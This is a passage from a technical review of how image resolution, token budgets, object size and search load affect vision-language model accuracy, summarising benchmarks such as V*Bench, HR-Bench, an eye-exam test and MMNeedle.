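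Centred pictures had a higher AUSC than pictures in the top left corner of the canvas in 19 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was under three points for most models. Schild and de Melo attribute it to a learned preference for the centre. In a model that does not resize the image, a picture in the top left corner keeps its original patch boundaries, while centring can shift them. The result therefore suggests that shifted boundaries do not cause most of the harm.

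White space could also be a problem in itself, because models rarely see wide white borders in training. To check this, Schild and de Melo took photographs from V\*Bench and painted everything irrelevant to the question white. All the models improved, so white areas are evidently less harmful than clutter. But the test can't rule out a small harmful effect, because the paint also removed objects that could have misled the models.

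In *Res-Bench*, padding had little effect. Adding blank borders to enlarge 448-pixel pictures to 896 pixels raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.3%, while enlarging them to 1,344 pixels gave 52.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer run of visual tokens draws more attention to the picture until the blank tokens start to dilute it. Compared with no padding, the models answered about 25 more questions correctly at 896 pixels and 8 fewer at 1,344, which is weak support for that explanation.

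### How many wrong answers a new size rescues

Schild and de Melo report PVS values between 0.29 and 0.49, which they take as evidence that many errors come from how the software cuts up the image rather than from a lack of ability. Llama 3.2 answered about half of the questions incorrectly at the original size, but they report that only 11.4% of all questions stayed wrong under every condition.

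The published PVS values seem too high for the definition. An appendix gives the share of all questions that changed from wrong to right. Dividing this by the share that was wrong at first should give the average PVS. For Llama 3.2 the result is 0.166, but the same table lists a PVS of 0.477. The higher figure may include every question that changed from wrong to right in at least one altered version.

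Random guessing could produce even a 17% rescue rate without any change in the details the model can detect. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly, picks at random among four options on the rest, and picks again whenever the picture changes. It scores 62.5% at the original size. One in five of its correct answers was picked at random, and three-quarters of those turn wrong after the change, so its AUSC is 0.85. A quarter of its wrong answers turn right, so its PVS is 0.25. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's figures are not very different, with an average AUSC of 0.863 and a rescue rate of about 17%.

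Guessing probably doesn't explain everything, because some of the real questions require a written answer, which is harder to guess correctly. But it does weaken the claim about Llama 3.2, since a model that guesses ten times among four options will be right at least once 94% of the time. The comparisons between types of padding are more reliable because they use the same model and questions, so guessing affects both sides.

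### When enlarging the whole picture helps

Several models in the same study became more accurate when Schild and de Melo enlarged the images to 1.5 times their size, and their accuracy fell only at larger scales. AUSC can't measure these gains because it excludes questions the models initially answered wrong.

*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2026) measured the net effect of changing resolution on newer models, using 11,221 questions from 29 benchmarks. Resizing every picture to about 4,096 visual tokens raised the average score of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 72.8% to 75.1%. A rule that enlarges pictures more if they contain finer patterns raised it to 75.5%, with 40% fewer input tokens than the fixed size. This rule improved the average scores of all four models tested, by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

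The gains came mostly on questions that depend on small visual differences. On BabyVision, a test of elementary visual skills, the rule raised the Qwen model's score from 47.2% to 70.9%. Some other scores fell, including Kimi K3's, which dropped from 52.0% to 44.3% on a test of world knowledge, where a sharper image would seldom supply the missing fact.

The gains must come from how the model uses the detail already present. Zhan and colleagues tried to reconstruct image patterns from the output of Qwen3.8's encoder with a simple linear method. Patterns that repeated more often than about every 42 pixels were mostly unrecoverable. Enlarging the image makes a fine pattern coarse enough for the encoder to preserve. In one photograph, the model counted three white stripes on a 63-pixel-wide shoe that had four. After the researchers enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the model counted all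 four.

Upsampling can help or hurt, depending on the model, the scale and the question. The losses in Schild and de Melo's study come from older models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and from enlargements of up to six times per side (36 times the pixels), so they are not a reason to avoid moderate enlargement with a current model.

### A formula for model size and visual tokens

The tests so far vary the image and hold the model fixed. Zhao and colleagues varied both to find out whether a larger language model or more visual tokens reduces errors more. They tested 26 models from five InternVL and Qwen series, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on HR-Bench, MME-RealWorld, TreeBench and V\*Bench. They resized each picture to six sizes, from 224 to 2,048 pixels on the longer side, and added a seventh size of 4,096 pixels for HR-Bench, for a total of 650 combinations of model,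 benchmark and size.

The seventh setting used the 8K version of HR-Bench, so it changed the content of the images as well as their size. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis without that setting and reached the same conclusions.

They describe the results with this formula:

error = e∞ + A / N^α + B / R^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the language model and R is the number of visual tokens. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two error terms shrink as N and R grow, and e∞ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited tokens. Because the terms are added together, extra tokens reduce the error by the same amount whatever the size of the language model.

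For Qwen3-VL on HR-Bench, with 6.6 billion parameters and 1,135 visual tokens, the formula gives an error of 0.001 + 0.036 + 0.343 = 0.380, or 62.0% accuracy. The last term is by far the largest, and it shrinks as the number of visual tokens grows, with an exponent of 0.162. Using four times as many tokens would reduce it to 0.274 and raise accuracy to 68.9%, while using a language model four times as large would raise accuracy only to 64.3%.

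Zhao and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each of the 20 pairings of model series and benchmark. Together the fits explain 89.8% of the variation in error and are typically off by about 4 percentage points. This is a good fit, though adjusting five numbers for each pairing gives the formula a lot of freedom to match the data. An alternative formula that multiplies the two effects did worse in 19 of the 20 pairings.

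The two families have similar exponents for language-model size but very different exponents for visual tokens (β). The median β was 0.17 for Qwen, while nine of InternVL's twelve estimates were 10, the highest value the search allowed. Taken literally, those estimates would mean that InternVL's errors fall extremely fast as visual tokens are added.

A simpler explanation is InternVL's tiling, which kept its largest average token count on V\*Bench only about 7% above its smallest. The formula has no term for sharpness, so the gains from sharper pictures appear as an effect of this small rise in tokens, and the InternVL exponents are weak evidence of a token's value.

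The practical advice is more reliable. When more compute is available, Zhao and colleagues recommend using more of it for visual tokens in Qwen and for a bigger language model in InternVL. They used the formula to choose among combinations of model and image size that they had left out of the fit, and the chosen combinations scored, on average, within 0.76 points of the best one.

### The questions that stay wrong

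Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through all the settings of a model series and called the resulting record a trajectory. Of 19,890 trajectories, 20.0% were correct more than 90% of the time, 49.4% fell in a middle group that usually improved with scale, and 30.7% were correct less than 20% of the time. The models' probability for the correct option rose by 0.239 in the middle group and by 0.014 in the mostly wrong group between the quarter of settings that used the least compute and the quarter that used the most.

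If the definition also requires almost no response to scale, 8% to 10% of trajectories qualify. About 18% of the questions stayed mostly wrong in all five series.

The trajectories show what happened to these questions at the tested sizes, while the fitted floor is a projection to infinite size, so the two need not match. In 12 of the 20 fits, the floor is 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, even though many questions never improved.

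Scaling may not solve the benchmark in practice even if the fitted floor is near zero. For InternVL2.5 on MME-RealWorld, the fitted floor is 0.001, but the exponent for model size is only 0.058. By that formula, a language model with 660 billion parameters would still get about 40% of the questions wrong. For InternVL3.5 on the same questions, the fitted floor is 0.46. A very slow decline and a high floor look almost the same over the range that Zhao and colleagues could test.

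Many of the floor estimates are also imprecise. For Qwen2.5-VL on TreeBench, the estimate is 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.54. The formula's predictions became less accurate when the researchers left out the smallest or largest models or images, and the floor lies much further outside the data than those models and images do.

Faulty questions can produce an error floor even when the models don't lack an ability, however precisely the floor is measured. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's questions, a perfect model has an error of 5%, and scaling will not reduce it. Four-option questions on which accuracy stays below 20% are especially suspect, because random guessing would get 25%. The models must consistently choose an option that the key marks as wrong. They may misread the images in the same way, or the key may be wrong.

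Lost detail can have the same effect. The 4K images in HR-Bench average about 4,000 pixels wide, but the models received them at no more than 2,048. If an object was already illegible at that size, a model would still get the question wrong, however large its language model was.

On V\*Bench, 17.6% of trajectories stayed mostly wrong. Most of these failures must come from the models, because the near-perfect human score largely rules out faulty questions and the photographs are small enough that 2,048 pixels preserves nearly all their detail. However, the small model that Wei and colleagues trained later scored over 90% without zooming, so the failures were not permanent. The share of trajectories that stayed mostly wrong was much higher on MME-RealWorld (39.3%) and TreeBench (40.8%). People would have to check those questions against the original images to tell whether the models or the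 tests are at fault.

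## Small objects: tokens per object and the number of things to find

Most questions about a large image concern one small part of it. Researchers describe the size of that part in four ways: its width in pixels in the original image, its share of the image's area, its width in pixels in the image the model receives, and its width in visual tokens. Benchmark papers often report the share of area, which is a poor guide to what a model receives.

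The 20-pixel car in the drone photo shows how much these measures can differ. The table treats the car as a square and uses the services' resizing rules, with an estimated pixel width for Gemini.

| Image sent | Source pixels | Share of area | Received pixels | Tokens per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photo (8,000 × 6,000 px) to Claude | 20 | 0.0008% | 5.5 | 0.20 |
| Half-size copy (4,000 × 3,000 px) to Claude | 10 | 0.0008% | 5.5 | 0.20 |
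| Full photo to Gemini, default | 20 | 0.0008% | about 6 | about 0.10 |
| Full photo to Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 0.0008% | 11.8 | 0.37 |
| Crop of 1,000 × 750 px to Claude | 20 | 0.05% | 20 | 0.71 |

The car occupies the same share of the image in the first four rows, but it is more than twice as wide in Qwen3.8-27B's input as in Claude's. Halving the size of the file halves the car's source width but leaves Claude's input unchanged. Gemini probably receives slightly more pixels of the car than Claude, but represents them with half as many tokens. Cropping leaves the car's source width at 20 pixels but raises S, the number of tokens per side, from 0.20 to 0.71.

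### Separating size from blur, clutter and position

Small objects in photographs usually differ from large ones in more than size. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) sorted the questions of two photo benchmarks into five groups by the relative size of their targets. All seven models they tested did worse on small targets. On TextVQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, the gap between groups was 21.8 points for BLIP-2, an open model, and 9.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-4V. With the photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the text in the two smallest groups covered at most 143 pixels, less than one 14 by 14 patch.

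However, the photographs with the smallest target text also contained about twice as many other pieces of text as those with the largest (14.9 on average, compared with 7.6). Small text also has fewer pixels, so it tends to be less sharp. To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues generated images of numbers in black Arial type on a white background and changed one property at a time. They tested five open models from 2023, with input sizes from 224 to 448 pixels. These models are now very old, so the method is more useful today than the exact scores.

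The researchers varied quality by shrinking a picture of a number and enlarging it back to its original size, so the number lost detail but kept its size and position. Scores rose steeply as the number's font size in the shrunken picture, roughly its height in pixels, went from 4 to 8, and then levelled off. The threshold was the same for all five models and for numbers of three, five and seven digits. People also find the text hard to read below that threshold, so the models probably failed there because the detail was gone.

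To test size, they enlarged text from font size 8, right at that threshold, by up to 5.5 times. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B read the larger text better, particularly when the numbers were long, while LLaVA-1.5's performance changed little. Qwen-VL-Chat, which was trained on about 25 million text-reading examples, read the small text as well as the large. This suggests that training can remove much of the disadvantage of small size.

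Distractors lowered the scores of all five models. The target was a number labelled "a" in the centre of the image, and the distractors were up to nine other numbers, labelled with other letters, at random positions around it. Qwen-VL-Chat had a perfect score at font size 12 however many distractors there were, but at font size 8 it lost 10 points as distractors were added. Small size therefore did affect this model once the image contained distractors.

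The text's location affected accuracy even when its size and quality were constant. Qwen-VL-Chat read the number almost perfectly in most positions, but its accuracy differed by 58 points between the best and worst ones. The journal version of the study, *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds that moving an object by only a few pixels can sharply reduce accuracy. If a test uses only one position, an error caused by the object's location can therefore be wrongly attributed to its size.

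### An eye exam for current models

Vohra and Xu ran a similar test on models from 2026, including the effects of the services' own resizing. Each image in their "eye exam" shows a random five-character code on a small white label, on a plain grey canvas. A thick red ring marks the label, so the model has little searching to do. The codes use 22 letters and digits, excluding look-alikes such as O and 0. Only an exact reading counts, so a blind guess would succeed about once in five million tries.

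The researchers printed the codes at ten sizes, with capital letters from 4 to 128 pixels tall, on four canvases from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. Each combination has 20 codes, so a full exam has 800 images. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and defined the readable height as the letter height at which a model reads half the codes correctly. The table gives this height in source pixels for selected models and settings.

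| Model and setting | 1,024 px canvas | 2,048 px canvas | 4,096 px canvas | 8,000 px canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ultra high | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
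| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest canvas, the minimum letter height each model could read was 6 pixels or less. On the largest, most models needed letters about three times as tall. For Claude Haiku 5.5, shrinking the image explains nearly all of the difference. Measured after shrinking, the smallest letters it could read were 4.7, 4.8, 4.4 and 4.0 pixels tall on the four canvases, so the model's own limit hardly changed.

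Claude's two sets of size limits provide a second check. On the large canvases, the newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones, so the readable height under the older limits should be 1.74 times as large. On the 8,000-pixel canvas, the measured ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4,096-pixel canvas, it was about 1.55 for both, lower than expected from shrinking alone.

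When the text's height in tokens was less than half the readable height, no model read any of the codes, and almost all of the models reported that they couldn't read the text.

### Why Gemini's results do not line up by token count

Gemini's default grid for a 4:3 image always has 38 by 28 tokens, so each token covers a square about 27 source pixels wide on the smallest canvas and about 211 pixels wide on the largest. From the smallest canvas to the largest, the minimum letter height Gemini 3.8 Flash could read rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels but fell from 0.15 to 0.06 of a token. If a letter had to span a fixed fraction of a token, the minimum would have risen almost eightfold, to about 33 pixels.

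This fits Vohra and Xu's estimate that Gemini shrinks only large images, to a width of 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at this level. Each token would then cover more of the original pixels in a large image than in a small one. The estimate comes from the readable heights. If the model always needs letters 4.2 pixels tall in the image it receives, and letters must be 13.2 pixels tall to be readable on the largest canvas, which is 8,000 pixels wide, then the received image is 8,000 × 4.2 / 13.2, or about 2,550, pixels wide.

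Qwen3.8-27B is a different kind of exception. Its host keeps the three smaller canvases at full size, so a letter of a given height has the same number of pixels and tokens on each, but the readable height still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. The three differ mainly in the amount of blank canvas around the label, which suggests that surrounding tokens can make small text harder to read even when they are blank.

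### From the eye exam to an 8K photo

Vohra and Xu use these curves to predict the smallest text each model can read in a 7,680 by 4,320 pixel photo at default settings. The predicted minimum height is 10 pixels for Qwen3.8-27B, 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 13 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and both Gemini models. The Qwen figure is the least certain because of the unexplained rise on smaller canvases. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photo, and its "high" setting would require letters 14 to 16 pixels high.

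These heights are closer to a minimum than to a safe size. A model still gets half the codes wrong at the readable height, and text in photographs is rarely black on white and circled in red. Recognising an object can also take more detail than reading a letter. In V\*Bench, the median target is 36 pixels across its shorter side, well above any of the predicted heights, yet Claude and Gemini models answered more of these questions correctly when they also received enlarged parts of the photograph.

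In *The Last Visible Pixel*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) present FineSightBench, a benchmark that uses canvases of 448 by 448 pixels, which none of the services shrinks. They chose this size because open models commonly accept inputs of 224 to 448 pixels. The targets measure between 4 and 48 pixels. In the perception tasks, the model has to recognise a letter, shape or object. In the reasoning tasks, it has to count small targets, put them in order or describe their arrangement.

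Accuracy on the perception tasks levelled off at a target size of about 12 pixels. Most models needed only 4 to 5 pixels in the eye exam, but the results are compatible. The eye exam figure is the size at which a model reads half of the codes correctly, which is well below the size at which its accuracy stops rising, and the two tests use different targets. A 12-pixel target spans 0.43 of a token's width for Claude and 0.375 for a model with 32-pixel tokens. Models can therefore recognise objects much smaller than one token, since each token summarises all the pixels in its square.

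On the reasoning tasks, however, models could recognise the larger targets individually but still made mistakes in counting and ordering them. More pixels per object won't fix these errors.

### Calculating tokens per object

Shi and colleagues turn object size into a quantity that a user can calculate before sending an image:

S = ms / t

Here m is the object's side length in source pixels, s is the number of received pixels per source pixel along one side, and t is a visual token's side length in received pixels. For an object that isn't square, m is the square root of its width times its height. Claude receives the drone photo at 27.65% of its original width and uses 28-pixel tokens, so the car has S = 20 × 0.2765 / 28 = 0.20.

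The token budget limits how large S can be when a model receives the whole image at once. An image of W by H source pixels, resized by a factor of s, needs about WHs² / t² tokens. If the budget is N tokens, s can be at most t√(N / (WH)). Substituting this into the first formula gives

S ≤ m√(N / (WH))

The token size t cancels out. Smaller tokens don't raise the ceiling unless the service also allows more of them.

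One of the architectural drawings in the study measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, or about 86.5 million in total, and contains symbols 74 pixels wide. With a budget of 2,500 tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, S is at most 74 × √(2,500 / 86,500,000) = 0.40. The model receives the drawing at a width of about 1,930 pixels, which shrinks each symbol to about 13 pixels, so a symbol that is clear in the original file covers less than half the width of a token.

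The ceiling rises slowly as the token budget grows. It is 0.55 with Claude's 4,784 tokens and 1.02 with Qwen3.8-27B's 16,384. Even at OpenAI's limit of 30,000 patches, twelve times the original budget, it is only 1.38. The user would have to shrink the drawing before sending it to Claude or OpenAI, because the original file exceeds their limits.

The number of tokens needed grows with the square of S, because an object that spans S tokens in each direction occupies S² tokens. The drawing has room for about 15,800 squares the size of one symbol, so covering it takes at least 15,800 tokens at S = 1 and 63,200 at S = 2. At S = 1.5, which Shi and colleagues use as a cautious default, the minimum is about 35,000 tokens, or 37,000 if separate views must overlap enough to keep every symbol whole.

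### How many tokens an object needs

To measure how S affects performance, Shi and colleagues gave models an image and a picture of one target symbol, and asked for the centre of every copy of the symbol in the image. An answer counts if it lies within half a symbol's width of a true centre, and recall is the share of copies found. Each image in the first test set has eight copies of the target and eight look-alikes on a white canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with thin grey lines. The researchers varied the width of the symbols from 8 to 64 pixels.

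Recall rose gradually with S for every model, without a sharp minimum size. Gemini 2.5 Flash found half the targets at S = 1.28, Qwen3-VL at 0.54 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.35. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 found half at an S below 0.3, which is close to or below the value for the smallest symbols tested.

Gemini's resolution setting lets users change the number of tokens while keeping the input image the same. On the same images with 8-pixel symbols, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 44% of the targets with about 257 tokens, 54% with 1,090 and 71% with 2,210. By Vohra and Xu's width estimates, Gemini wouldn't shrink a 1,024-pixel image at any of these settings, so the gain probably came from the extra tokens and not from extra detail.

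The eye exam shows little sign of the same effect. On its 1,024-pixel canvas, Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters of 4.4 pixels at the low setting and 4.2 pixels at ultra high. The exam's smallest letters were 4 pixels tall, so it may have been unable to detect a larger improvement. Or extra tokens may help more with finding unmarked symbols than with reading a marked label. Either way, an S value measured on one task may not apply to another.

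For models that use more tokens for larger images, enlarging an image tests whether the extra tokens help. When the researchers doubled the width and height of images with 8-pixel symbols, GPT-5.6's recall rose from 0.65 to 0.83, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.62. This resembles the result of the 2024 study, in which larger text with no extra detail helped most models but not all.

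S also mattered on 34 real drawings. The researchers scored these with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of reported points that are correct. The logarithm of S accounted for 62% of the variation in F1 between drawings for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other causes, such as crowded lines and similar symbols, could explain the rest.

Newer models can work with fewer tokens per object. Shi and colleagues measured the value of S at which both recall and precision reach 90% on controlled images with eight targets.

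| Model | S needed | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.58 to 1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| GPT-6.1 | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.38 |

Both Gemini models receive about 1,090 tokens per image, so the difference between them comes from how well they use those tokens. The minimum number of tokens needed is proportional to the square of S, so improving S from 0.76 to 0.29 reduces it almost sevenfold. For the large drawing, the minimum would fall from about 9,100 tokens to 1,300, assuming the drawing were as easy as the test images. Sending the whole image already gives Gemini 3.8 Flash the S it needs on 19 of the 34 drawings, and Gemini 4 on 32.

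These recall figures also depend on whether a model reports positions in the expected format. When asked for pixel coordinates, Gemini 4 sometimes gave them on a scale of 0 to 1,000 instead, and its recall on the drawings was at most 0.53 under every interpretation tried. When the prompt explicitly asked for the 0 to 1,000 scale, recall was 0.85. An evaluator who had not noticed the mix-up could have blamed the low recall on the small size of the symbols.

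### Load: how much one request asks for

A model may recognise each object on its own and still fail to find them all. Shi and colleagues use "load", or L, for everything a model must search and report in a single request, including the targets, the look-alikes, the area to search and the other content in that area. They have no single unit for load and mostly use the number of targets as a rough measure.

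For one part of the load, reporting positions, they derive a minimum in bits. Suppose n targets lie independently at random positions in an area A, and a reported point may be off by a distance of at most τ. Finding all the targets then requires at least about

n log₂(A / (nπτ²))

bits of information about their positions. For 40-pixel symbols on a canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a tolerance of 20 pixels, this is about 17 bits for two targets and 300 bits for 96. A model whose answer carried only 150 bits about their positions could find about half of the 96 at best, however clearly it received them. The formula doesn't include the effort of searching the image or rejecting look-alikes.

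To test load separately from size, the researchers increased the number of targets from 2 to 96 while keeping the canvas and the 40-pixel symbols the same. Each image had as many look-alikes as targets. S stayed constant for each model, though it differed between models.

| Model | S | Recall with 2 targets | Recall with 96 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
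| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two but only about 21 when there were 96, although every symbol was the same size in its input. Models stopped listing too early, placed points less accurately or reported look-alikes. The limit on answer length doesn't explain these failures, since 335 of the 336 answers in the experiment ended normally. Each recall figure is based on only six images, so small differences mean little, but the drops for the weaker models are far too large to dismiss for that reason.

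The experiment can't separate the effects of more targets, more look-alikes and closer spacing, because all three changed together. In another test, the canvas grew from 1.0 to 8.4 million pixels while the 16 targets stayed the same size. GPT-5.6's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.91, even though it receives all of these canvases at full size. Qwen3.8-27B had a similar but more severe difficulty with larger blank canvases in the eye exam. Adding up to 640 thin grey lines per million pixels had little effect on any model.

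### Eight tiles in one picture

Real drawings give a model more to process than symbols on a clean canvas. Shi and colleagues cut 14 large drawings into tiles and sent the tiles to GPT-5.6 either one at a time or several to an image, separated by grey lines. The number of tokens per symbol stayed the same. Recall was 0.77 with one tile per image, 0.74 with two, 0.68 with four and 0.47 with eight.

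An image with eight tiles contained a median of only four targets, yet the same model had found 99% of 96 targets on the clean canvas. The number of targets is an incomplete measure of load, since the model also had to search eight times as much of a drawing full of walls, labels and other symbols. Claude Sonnet 5.5's recall fell less, from 0.98 with single tiles to 0.88 with eight, but its service shrank the larger packed images, so that drop reflects both S and load.

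Floor plans gave similar results. GPT-5.6's F1 score on a section of a plan fell by 0.22 when eight other sections were added around it. The symbols in many of the larger plans also had fewer tokens, but the score fell by 0.23 even in plans where S stayed above 1.

Most V\*Bench questions ask about one or two objects, so a model can do well on them and still miss most of the symbols on a crowded drawing. Counting questions are far more demanding, which may partly explain why models in ZoomBench still gave many wrong counts even when they received only the relevant crop.

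### How much newer models can handle

The newest models can find many more targets, at least when the symbols are well separated. In a further test at S = 1.5, with 12 images for each number of targets, GPT-6.1 had a recall of 1.00 with 324 targets, the most that fitted into its input. Gemini 4 found 99% of 42 targets, also the most that fitted, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash found 67%. GPT-5.6 found 91% of 128 targets but only 29% of 324.

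Many of the failures on images with the most targets were empty answers. With 324 targets per image, GPT-5.6 returned an empty list for 6 of the 12 images. With 196, Claude Opus 5.5 found all the targets in each of ten images and returned nothing for the other two, so its average recall was 0.83. When a model finds every target in similar images, an empty answer more likely means that it failed to produce the list than that it failed to detect the symbols.

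Low S and high load need different remedies. A high-resolution setting raises S but doesn't reduce the load, and raising S for a whole image multiplies the number of tokens by the square of the increase. Splitting the image into separate requests at the same scale reduces the load of each request. This adds few tokens for GPT, Claude and Qwen models, because their token counts scale with image area.

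A few results fit neither explanation. GPT-5.6's F1 score on the 14 large drawings fell from 0.89 to 0.33 when the researchers replaced copies 1,600 pixels wide with much larger ones, although the content was the same and each symbol gained tokens. GPT-5.4's recall fell by 0.60 on controlled images that the researchers enlarged to 2,048 pixels and OpenAI's service then shrank. All four clear exceptions that Shi and colleagues found involved OpenAI models with images larger than the study's standard input. Misplaced points may be part of the cause. On large drawings at native resolution, GPT-5.6 missed 35% of the symbols but added false points equal to 24% of the true number, so its counts were more accurate than its positions.

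## Grids of photographs: finding one image among many

When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one image, GPT-5.6 missed more symbols than when it received the tiles one at a time. Some benchmark makers deliberately create this situation by joining unrelated photographs into a grid-composed image, with one photograph in each cell, and asking the model to find a particular one. The target photograph is called the needle and the others the haystack, terms taken from tests of language models in which a researcher hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it.

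Grids are easy to make and control. Software places the needle and records its position, so nobody has to label the answer. An evaluator can add as many photographs as the test needs and pick them at random or for their resemblance to the needle. Random placement also protects against memorisation, because even a model trained on every photograph must still find the cell that holds the needle. Grids also get around limits on the number of images per request. In 2024, GPT-4o accepted only ten images at high quality, but ten grids of 64 photographs hold 640.

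### How MMNeedle works

In *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced MMNeedle, which varies both the number of canvases and the number of photographs on each. They resized photographs from COCO to 256 by 256 pixels and joined them into square canvases of 1×1, 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8 photographs. The largest canvas measures 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. Each request contains one or ten canvases.

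Suppose M is 10 and N is 8. The software draws ten canvases of 64 photographs each and picks one photograph as the needle, say row 5, column 2 of the third canvas. COCO supplies a caption for it. The model receives the canvases, the instructions and the caption, and must reply with only the canvas, row and column, in this case "3, 5, 2", or with "-1" if no photograph matches. A model that picks a cell at random has a 1 in 640 (10 × 8 × 8) chance of being right, or about 0.16%.

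The benchmark has three measures. Existence accuracy is the share of requests in which the model is right about whether the needle is present. Any reply other than "-1" counts as a claim that it is. Index accuracy is the share in which the model names the right canvas. Exact accuracy also requires the right row and column. In the example, the reply "3, 5, 4" counts towards existence and index accuracy but not exact accuracy.

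### How scores fall as the grids grow

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested each single-needle setting with 1,000 requests that contained the needle and 1,000 that did not. The table shows exact accuracy, in percent, for four commercial models on the requests with a needle.

| Images in the request | Photographs | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
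| 1 canvas, 2 × 2 | 4 | 25.0 | 94.6 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 52.3 |
| 1 canvas, 4 × 4 | 16 | 6.3 | 83.0 | 39.9 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 canvas, 8 × 8 | 64 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 29.8 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 single photographs | 10 | 10.0 | 97.0 | 89.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| 10 canvases, 2 × 2 | 40 | 2.5 | 81.8 | 45.2 | 34.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 canvases, 4 × 4 | 160 | 0.6 | 26.9 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 canvases, 8 × 8 | 640 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

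The score depends on more than the number of photographs. GPT-4o did better with 160 photographs on ten canvases than with 64 on one, so dense canvases were its main difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro did far worse with the 160, and named the right canvas only 17.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. With ten 8 × 8 canvases, GPT-4o named the right canvas only 17.8% of the time, so most of its failures there began with choosing the wrong canvas.

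GPT-4o did worse when asked to find several photographs at once. On a single 4 × 4 canvas, it scored 83% with one caption, 57% with two and 6% with five. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which gives credit only if every location is right. If GPT-4o had kept its 83% accuracy on each photograph, it would still have scored about 69% with two captions and 39% with five. The rest of the drop reflects lower accuracy per photograph, which was 74% with two captions and 50% with five. The tests with several captions used only 100 requests each.

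### When the needle is missing

When there was no needle, GPT-4o correctly replied "-1" 89.4% of the time with ten separate photographs but only 1.3% of the time with ten 4 × 4 canvases, where it otherwise gave a location. Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models best at finding needles also tend to hallucinate more, and they describe Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro as robust when the needle is missing.

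That robustness mostly disappears when we compare these results with those for requests that did contain a needle. The table shows how often each model replied "-1" when given ten 8 × 8 canvases.

| Model | "-1" when the needle was missing | "-1" when the needle was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53.4% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.2% |

None of the three models could reliably tell whether a needle was present. They differed mainly in which answer they gave when they couldn't tell. A high score on requests without a needle therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the model answers that there is no needle when there is one.

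GPT-4o may also have named a location because it was instructed to find the photograph that "best matches" the caption. Even when the photograph the caption describes is missing, some of the 640 everyday photographs may fit it reasonably well.

### Similar photographs and printed labels

MMNeedle uses randomly chosen photographs. In ComplexGrid, one of HRScene's two synthetic tests, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues made the search harder by filling the grid with pictures that resemble the needle. They used BLIP, a model that relates images to text, to rank a large set of photographs by similarity to the needle. A 10 × 10 grid contains the needle and its 99 closest matches. Each photograph has its row and column numbers printed underneath, and white gaps separate the photographs. The model being tested receives the needle's caption and must give the exact row and column.

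In this design, larger grids have more distractors, but the distractors are less like the needle on average. A 3 × 3 grid would use only the eight closest matches, while a 10 × 10 grid also includes photographs much further down the ranking. The researchers published the scores by grid size only as charts, without exact figures.

They did publish figures for a comparison of layouts on 10 × 10 grids, where random answers would score 1%. All scores are percentages.

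| Layout | Qwen2-VL 7B | Qwen2-VL 72B | InternVL2 8B | InternVL2 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs edge to edge | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| White gaps only | 2.3 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
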